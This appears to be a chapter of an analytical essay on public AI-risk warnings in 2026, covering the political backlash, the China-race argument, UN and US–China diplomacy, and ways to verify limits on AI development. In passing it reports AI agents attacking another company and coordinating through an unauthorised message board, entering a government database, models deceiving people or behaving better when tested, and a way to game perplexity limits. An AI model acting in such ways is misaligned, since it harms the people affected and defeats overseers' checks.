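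Amodei's early attempt to turn worry into cooperation had little success. In 2017 he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the company's executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept returning to how to raise more money and win. Alexander takes Hedley's account from *The New Yorker*.

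## The political backlash and the appeal to a race with China

In 2017 Brockman wanted to know how holding back would help OpenAI win. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax and said only China would gain from a slowdown. By October politicians of both parties were complaining about the companies, often for opposite reasons. This was a backlash, which goes beyond disbelief to active opposition to a warning, its authors or their proposals.

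### From a resignation to a White House accord

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also spoke of "excessive paranoia of China", which could help people inside the companies justify pushing ahead. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's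 research on making AI behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike the open letters of 2023, this warning has a date, between March and September 2027, but because Amodei said only that this "could" happen, he would not be proved wrong if it didn't.

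Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

On Sunday, in Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday he wrote on social media that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put fears about AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

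Trump's allies had already called the alarm artificial. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had described it as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the uproar was a "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

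Two weeks later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Although he had denied the danger, Trump was accepting a mild version of the remedy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

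In October the complaints came from both parties. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, quotes a letter in which Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the industry was failing to sell the value of AI and was out of touch with ordinary Americans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centres.

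In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

### Disbelief, distrust and opposition to the remedy

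Trump denied the danger, distrusted the people who warned of it, and opposed slowing down. Most other critics took only one or two of these positions.

Few of them said there was no danger. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, came closest; he had called the risks overblown. On the day of the posts, Trump phoned him during an onstage interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia sells the chips most companies use to train AI, so Huang has at least as clear a financial interest in calming fears as Amodei may have in raising them. Share prices slipped that morning because a slowdown might reduce demand for chips and data centres.

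Distrust of the speakers was much more common, and people who agree on little else shared it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to go public. He did not want the industry to regulate itself. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. In a conservative newspaper, Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reported that critics suspected a plan to push aside American companies that favour open-source models.

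Anthropic's handling of its own incidents helped its critics. According to Curi, Amodei attended the White House meeting in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. But Amodei had proposed evaluators who would report incidents, so any delay in reporting Anthropic's own was bound to look bad.

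A costly signal might have reduced the distrust. In mid-September TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that no company had said which of its upcoming models it would delay. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October after it did badly in alignment tests. Shelving the model was costly for OpenAI, but a company may also hold back a model because customers would find it unreliable.

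Some critics objected only to the proposed remedy, and not all of them wanted less regulation. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who works on AI safety laws, thought that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company really wanted to stop states from regulating it. Anthropic faced the same suspicion in October, when it proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws and defined a catastrophe as an incident that killed at least 50 people. It later backed away from parts of the bill.

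The accusations also cannot both be true of the same rules, though both could be false. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the regulation would do that, their request is a costly signal and good evidence that they are sincere. Sacks thinks the rules would protect the leading companies, in which case the request costs them little and is not evidence of sincerity.

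### Public opinion

Most Americans disagree with Trump about the pace of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

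These figures do not show that 73 per cent of Americans expect a catastrophe, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be "somewhat concerned". People may also think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs or dislike a nearby data centre. Neither poll result shows what people would give up for a slowdown, or what they would choose if they thought China would continue anyway. In the 63-country study of climate messages, frightening material made people share more but not work harder for the cause, so politicians may be right to doubt how much voters would sacrifice.

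In 2002 officials warned about Iraq and used their control of intelligence to win over the public, whereas in 2026 the public was already worried about AI and the president tried to calm it. That worry partly explains the complaint Curi heard in Washington that AI executives talk too much about catastrophe. Lawmakers, facing voters who disliked AI, blamed the executives for making matters worse.

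Critics also say that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi did not find this in their experiments. Participants read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and whichever they read, they worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe did make readers more worried about it, which suggests that dire warnings do not simply put ordinary people off. However, reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from following months of argument in which a president takes sides.

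### Whether the warnings caused the backlash

Amodei himself had blamed exaggerated warnings for an earlier backlash. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) says that some of the least sensible voices drew the most attention in 2023 and 2024. He says they sounded religious or like science fiction, and called for extreme measures that the evidence did not justify. He thought a backlash was already inevitable then and that opinion would split along cultural lines. He gave no data for this, and it suited him to blame other people's tone. Eight months later he was warning about a takeover of the internet, and a senator was accusing him of causing panic.

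The order of events in September fits his explanation. Trump's posts came two days after Amodei's essay and six days after Coxon's resignation, and one of the posts named Amodei. The warnings very probably affected when Trump spoke and how angrily.

But opposition to regulation is much older. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight. The next month Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its first target was Bores. On the morning of Trump's posts, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) already described a federal consensus on regulation as "almost unimaginable this year".

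Basu's account of the "hoax" posts lists Trump's reasons for liking AI, including a booming stock market, new power plants and factories, and a race that America was winning. He would have had the same reasons even if every warning had been carefully worded.

Differences between countries also suggest that the tone of the warnings was not the main cause of the backlash, since governments everywhere heard the warnings of early September but reacted differently. Europe and China called for guardrails while Trump was dismissing the danger, according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026). The comparison is rough, because Europe has few leading AI companies to protect and the Chinese government may have enjoyed the contrast with Trump.

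Party affiliation does not explain everything either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The vote came after the sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024, which Amodei thought had made gridlock certain. Senators had other motives, such as protecting children and their states' powers, but Republicans were willing to vote to leave state AI laws in place.

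No study seems to have tested how strong warnings affect legislators, or compared this backlash with what milder warnings would have produced. The best guess is that partisan and commercial interests would have led to opposition anyway, and that the warnings gave opponents an occasion to attack and a person to target.

### Whether slowing down would let China win

Trump answered one claim about a threat with another, that China would overtake America if America regulated AI. Amodei (2026) uses a version of the same argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A claim about a rival can be inflated in the same four ways as a claim about a common danger.

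| | What the claim implies | The evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | If America slows down, China will overtake it | Plausible after a long American halt, unlikely after one short delay |
| Severity | The country that comes second loses for good | Nobody has shown how a lead of some months would become permanent |
| Nearness | China is so close that any delay matters | Its models are months behind, but it is much further behind in chips |
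| Certainty | Politicians state it as fact | Outsiders can test the models China releases, but not secret ones or its government's intentions |

In November the research group Epoch AI estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, and China could spread its chips among many smaller centres. Still, it suggests that the American lead depends heavily on chips, and a slowdown in training models would not take those away.

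The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller. In mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second. In early December, the strongest model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best downloadable models were some months behind the leading American models, which Alibaba said its newest model rivalled.

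A slowdown would erase that lead only if it lasted long enough. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep up their present speed, one 90-day delay, the upper end of Amodei's proposal, would halve the lead, and a second would end it. If they learn partly from American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. The claim that slowing down hands China the lead is therefore a fair objection to an open-ended American halt, but it exaggerates the risk of one short delay.

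The claim about severity is the weakest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which AI capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Factories, energy, allies and engineers matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

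Kaufmann's third sign of threat inflation is a double standard in weighing evidence. It applies to anyone who calls extinction from AI speculative but accepts that losing the race to China would be a disaster, since both forecasts assume extremely powerful AI. The forecasts differ somewhat, because AI could help an army a good deal without being able to escape human control, but that more modest advantage would not give one side a permanent lead.

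Trump also claimed certainty about what China wanted. He wrote that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had "just announced" that China would not hold AI back, but Stan points out that he gave no source. Voters could not check Kennedy's claim of a missile gap because the evidence was secret. Voters today can check more, since anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models, though this does not show what the Chinese army or its spies are using.

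### Aschenbrenner and his critics

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and superintelligence to follow within a few years. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that China would try to catch up by building its own and by stealing American models from poorly guarded laboratories. He concluded that the American government should take over the work, keep it secret and get far enough ahead to have time for safety work. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

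Critics who draw on Sears object that Aschenbrenner identifies the danger as China rather than superintelligence. His essays use "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Word counts prove little, but these critics also question his plan to build a lead that would let America be careful. They argue that a government that thinks its survival depends on being first will find it very hard to slow down, however far ahead it is. The Manhattan Project continued after the Americans learned that Germany had no bomb. If China believed that America was about to make nuclear deterrence useless, it would also have a reason to attack first.

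The same critics see an opportunity that negotiators lacked in 1946. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither country would have to give it up while the other still had it.

The argument about the lead is convincing, but the claim that essays like Aschenbrenner's create the race they describe is less so. In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China did recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. But the United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before most people had heard of Aschenbrenner.

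Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has written about talk of an AI race since 2018. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, he and Stephen Cave distinguished the risks of such talk from those of an actual race and of someone winning it. Talk alone can lead developers to neglect safety and governments to avoid cooperation, even if the supposed rival isn't racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first, and that its policy put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He also described how American companies had used the race as an argument against regulation.

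In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws. By September 2026, Altman was writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Coxon's remark about paranoia suggests that citing competition with China can also persuade people inside the companies to go faster, even when they are already worried about safety.

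### The case that the rivalry is real

Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence was mostly about the Chinese government's aims up to 2025, and aims can change. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, has long said that he wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba named superintelligence as his company's goal. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders despite having far fewer good chips, so they might do much better with more.

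A lead could also matter without being decisive. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 used an American model to break into several organisations. A government with a better model of its own could do more of this, even without superintelligence.

Showing that China isn't racing now doesn't help much either. In the example with a lead at stake, a country gained most by racing when the other held back. If China could see that America had stopped, it would have a stronger reason to race than it has today. China could also promise to stop and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

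These are good reasons for the United States not to stop alone and to want proof that China is keeping any promise it makes. But they do not make AI safer or justify refusing to talk to China. Amodei, who takes the rivalry as seriously as anyone in the industry, wants to keep denying China advanced chips while negotiating with it about safety. Altman asked the government for help with "international coordination". Around the time of his accord with the six companies, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress at his summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

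## What AI warnings have achieved between states

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a line for reporting incidents. That is a small result for more than three years of public warnings, but the two leading AI powers have agreed on little else this specific.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

In November 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. Their declaration, which both the United States and China signed, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The meeting led to a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio. The signatories promised to keep discussing the risks, but took on no duty that another government could accuse them of breaking.

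Warnings were probably the main cause of the Bletchley Declaration, since AI had not yet caused incidents like those of 2026. But the British government also wanted to lead on AI safety, and signing required almost nothing of the other signatories.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved to investment and sharing the benefits of AI. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Scientists were still as worried as before, and Bengio's group had published its first full report only two weeks earlier, but governments had changed their priorities. France had investment to announce, and Trump had just returned to office. The main AI treaty from this period, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, is about human rights and democracy rather than catastrophe.

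The United Nations moved more slowly. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that an advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, modeled on those for climate change and atomic radiation. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, along with a yearly meeting of governments. Many countries cared less about catastrophe than about the gap between rich and poor countries in computers and skills. Western governments mostly wanted independent experts on the panel, while poorer countries insisted on a say in choosing them. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

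### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

A year later France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, called a meeting for 23 September. It was the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Recent incidents had made the meeting timely. The UN panel had just described how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database.

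Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported. Amodei said that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said that competing countries had sometimes cooperated on a powerful new technology and should do so again.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei made requests, set out in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), that were milder than their descriptions of the danger. None of them asked the Council to stop or cap development. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure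 channels for sharing newly found weaknesses. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests, a notification system, and ways for states to verify one another's promises.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also spoke. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done, but he warned against talk of AI that relies on fear and science fiction. He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He favoured more open-source AI as the remedy, which benefits Hugging Face's business because the company distributes open models.

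*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese news agency report, records the governments' replies. The French foreign minister said AI must not develop faster than people can understand and control it, and called for common rules under the UN. China's ambassador asked for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Britain's foreign secretary said the benefits would come only with regulation, and that governments should make companies be open about what they do. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI, but said each state should decide how, and that any talks should be between governments.

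These five countries are the Council's permanent members, and each can veto a binding decision. The American and Russian positions ruled out such a decision. The meeting was a briefing, so it required no vote and created no obligations.

### The American and Chinese line for incidents

The United States and China held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talks between their governments.

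On Sunday 20 September, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on the last day of the visit that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, 26 September, the two governments announced two things they had agreed:

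- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November
- a channel for communicating about AI incidents

The two governments published slightly different summaries. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it artificial intelligence. The White House did not define "incident".

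The two sides seem to have made little progress on the details since then. Before the November meeting, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, listed what they still had to settle: which risks count as major, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) adds that they disagreed about who decides whether a threat is serious. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent promised a direct alert channel and an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after one.

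Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as set for that month. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. As of early December, there is a promise to have a channel but no published rule about when anyone must use it.

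The military understanding extends the 2024 one from nuclear weapons to other major operations, but compliance is even harder to check. Huxiu relays a CNN report about an American operation in the spring, in which an analyst used a chatbot to produce a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. A rule requiring human involvement would not have stopped the operation, because humans had taken part in every decision and believed the chatbot's report until the last moment.

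### Warnings, incidents and other interests

Huxiu's author suspects the story of the ship led to the incident channel, because CNN published it two days before the New York talks. But the leaders had agreed in May to hold talks, and Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* shows that officials were already expecting a meeting in mid-September. The speeches to the Security Council can't explain the channel either, since Bessent had proposed it three days earlier.

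The warnings could also prompt diplomacy without the president believing them. Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, and six days later his Treasury secretary asked China for an alert system.

The summer's incidents came too late to cause the decision to talk, but they probably shaped what the two sides talked about. On 3 September, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) cited the growing number of incidents as a reason for urgency. By 21 September, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) was naming runaway agents as a main risk the hotline was meant to address.

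Trade also mattered. The first exchange on AI took place during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the channel as part of a wider set of trade and military discussions. Both governments wanted a calmer relationship, and announcing an AI hotline required few concessions. They left out a subject that would have required larger ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks did not cover American limits on chip exports, which Washington tightened again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

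| Result | What governments undertook | What seems to have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | To keep discussing the risks | Mainly warnings, and Britain's wish to lead |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | General aims, with no duties | Investment, and wider access to AI |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | To receive its reports, but not to act on them | Warnings, and poorer countries' wish for a say |
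| Security Council meeting, 2026 | Nothing | Incidents, warnings and France's turn as president |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | To set one up, on terms not yet public | Trade talks and fear of misunderstanding, with incidents shaping the content |

The two governments have also cooperated on regulating AI less. Domino Theory reports that, at a G20 meeting, both signed principles that discourage laws written specifically for AI.

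### How much two governments have to agree on

Possible agreements differ in how much of the danger both sides must believe in.

| Agreement | What both governments must believe | What they would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | An accident could look like an attack | Very little |
| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Such weapons would not help them | That models refuse to help, and that no state has a secret programme |
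| Common tests | The same abilities are dangerous | That the tested model is the one in use |
| Limits on development | The danger outweighs the value of a lead | Chips, data centres and what runs on them |

Incident notices require the least agreement about AI's dangers. A government that thinks extinction from AI is science fiction can still want to know whether an intrusion into its power grid was deliberate. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy describes this as a shared concern, because countries that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A good precedent is the convention that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, which requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation may cross a border.

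Notices of accidental intrusions need little verification because the receiving country usually has its own evidence of the intrusion, but they do need a clear threshold for reporting. Suppose that one country's agents carry out ten serious intrusions, five by accident and five on orders. If the country reports every accident and passes off one attack as an accident, five of its six notices are true, and the other side can safely treat the four unreported cases as attacks. If embarrassment keeps the country from reporting two of the accidents, a rival that still treats every unreported case as an attack will be wrong about two of the six.

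Governments can also report only what companies tell them, so a hotline between governments is of little use if the company responsible for an incident takes months to tell its own government. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian database in June, but the government did not hear of it until September.

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would require slightly more. States already renounced such weapons in the convention of 1972, so a government that doubts AI could help build them loses nothing by signing. Checking whether companies comply is fairly practical. Testers can ask a model for help with forbidden steps and see whether it refuses, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. But if a company releases a model for anyone to download, users can remove its refusals. Checking whether states comply is much harder. The convention has no inspectors, and the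 Soviet Union violated it.

Common tests require agreement on which abilities are dangerous and what score should cause alarm, and someone has to run them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither China nor the United States has a body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI. It lists eight Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake, including the army, while the American process is voluntary and several agencies want to run it. Results would also be hard to verify, because a company could submit one model and use another, and some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Sharing the questions would help a rival train its models to pass.

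In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries modestly exchange good technical practice without negotiating a treaty. They want senior officials to bring technical experts with them, because the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled.

Limits on development are the most demanding commitment, because promising to slow down exposes a country to cheating by others in a way that notifying others of an incident does not.

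### What anyone could measure

In 2026 people at AI companies made several proposals for slowing development. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Its request is easier to accept because a government can fund research on verification before deciding how worried to be.

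Amodei's November plan is a proposal for American law, so it would not bind a Chinese company. Besides tests and a waiting period, it would put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A country with such evaluators could later offer their work to other countries as evidence that it was keeping a promise.

Computing power is the traditional thing to count. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about the scale of the largest runs of recent years, would take 100,000 chips about a month if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. The same run would take 1,000 chips almost eight years. Large data centres are easy to find because they show up on satellite photographs and use as much electricity as a city.

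But developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. After two years at that pace, the thousand chips could match the original model in about 80 days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, so a cap fixed at that level would have missed them.

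On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limiting AI's ability instead. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words.

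In his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the idea, but raised three objections to perplexity. It misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting the next word.

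A company could game perplexity very simply, by mixing a model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The probability given to the correct word would fall by almost half, so perplexity would nearly double. But the model's guesses would stay in the same order, and the company could remove the random half at any time to restore the full model. An inspector would need access to the model itself to notice.

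The objections are strong against perplexity as the only measure. They are weaker against a limit on ability, which could combine several tests, though each added test gives negotiators something else to disagree about. The planners of 1946 had an advantage because merely running a uranium mine would have broken their rules, whereas a data centre has thousands of lawful uses.

### Warning without spending credibility

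A speaker who wants governments to go beyond incident notices has to change what they believe about the danger, and also wants them to believe the next warning. Giving a probability helps if people will be able to observe whether the event happens. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-caused national blackout at 50 per cent a year and another puts it at 5 per cent. Three years without a blackout are about seven times as likely if the second expert is right, so listeners soon learn whom to trust. They would learn almost nothing from those three years if the estimates were 5 per cent and 1 per cent. A forecast of extinction can't build its author's credibility by coming true, because nobody would survive to see it. Warners can do better by giving probabilities and dates for the smaller accidents they expect first.

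Fixing a threshold in advance, as DuPont did in 1975, prevents people from changing the standard later. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, but that the judgment was "based on what we expect from future models" and not on what it had observed. Acting early may be prudent, but it defeats most of the purpose of a fixed threshold, because outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation.

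Independent evaluators can make a company's claims more believable if the company cannot silence them. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access much like that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with four groups, and can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR said in November that an earlier Anthropic report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it would help competitors. This is a real dilemma for a company that fears a race, but the redactions mean readers must take METR's word for the most important part. Chinese officials have less reason to take the word of an American group working inside an American company. Evaluators from both countries,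 or from a third one, would persuade them more.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its tasks. Shelving it delayed OpenAI only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. The decision would be better evidence of concern if OpenAI let outsiders see the test results.

Governments can send costly signals too, and so far the American ones suggest competition rather than cooperation. Bessent said after Shenzhen, days after new chip restrictions, that American laboratories must keep their lead. A Chinese official who hears an American warning about frontier AI may well suspect a plan to keep China behind. *AI's greatest risk* (2025), published in the Inquirer by an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues that warnings fail to bring cooperation for this reason, since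 each power describes the risk in terms that suit it. Europeans talk about ethics, China about a global public good, and Americans about frontier models, which makes American companies indispensable. The argument explains much of the diplomacy but goes too far when it calls AI risk "constructed", because the break-in to Hugging Face's servers happened regardless of how anyone described it.

### Whether careful warnings would be ignored

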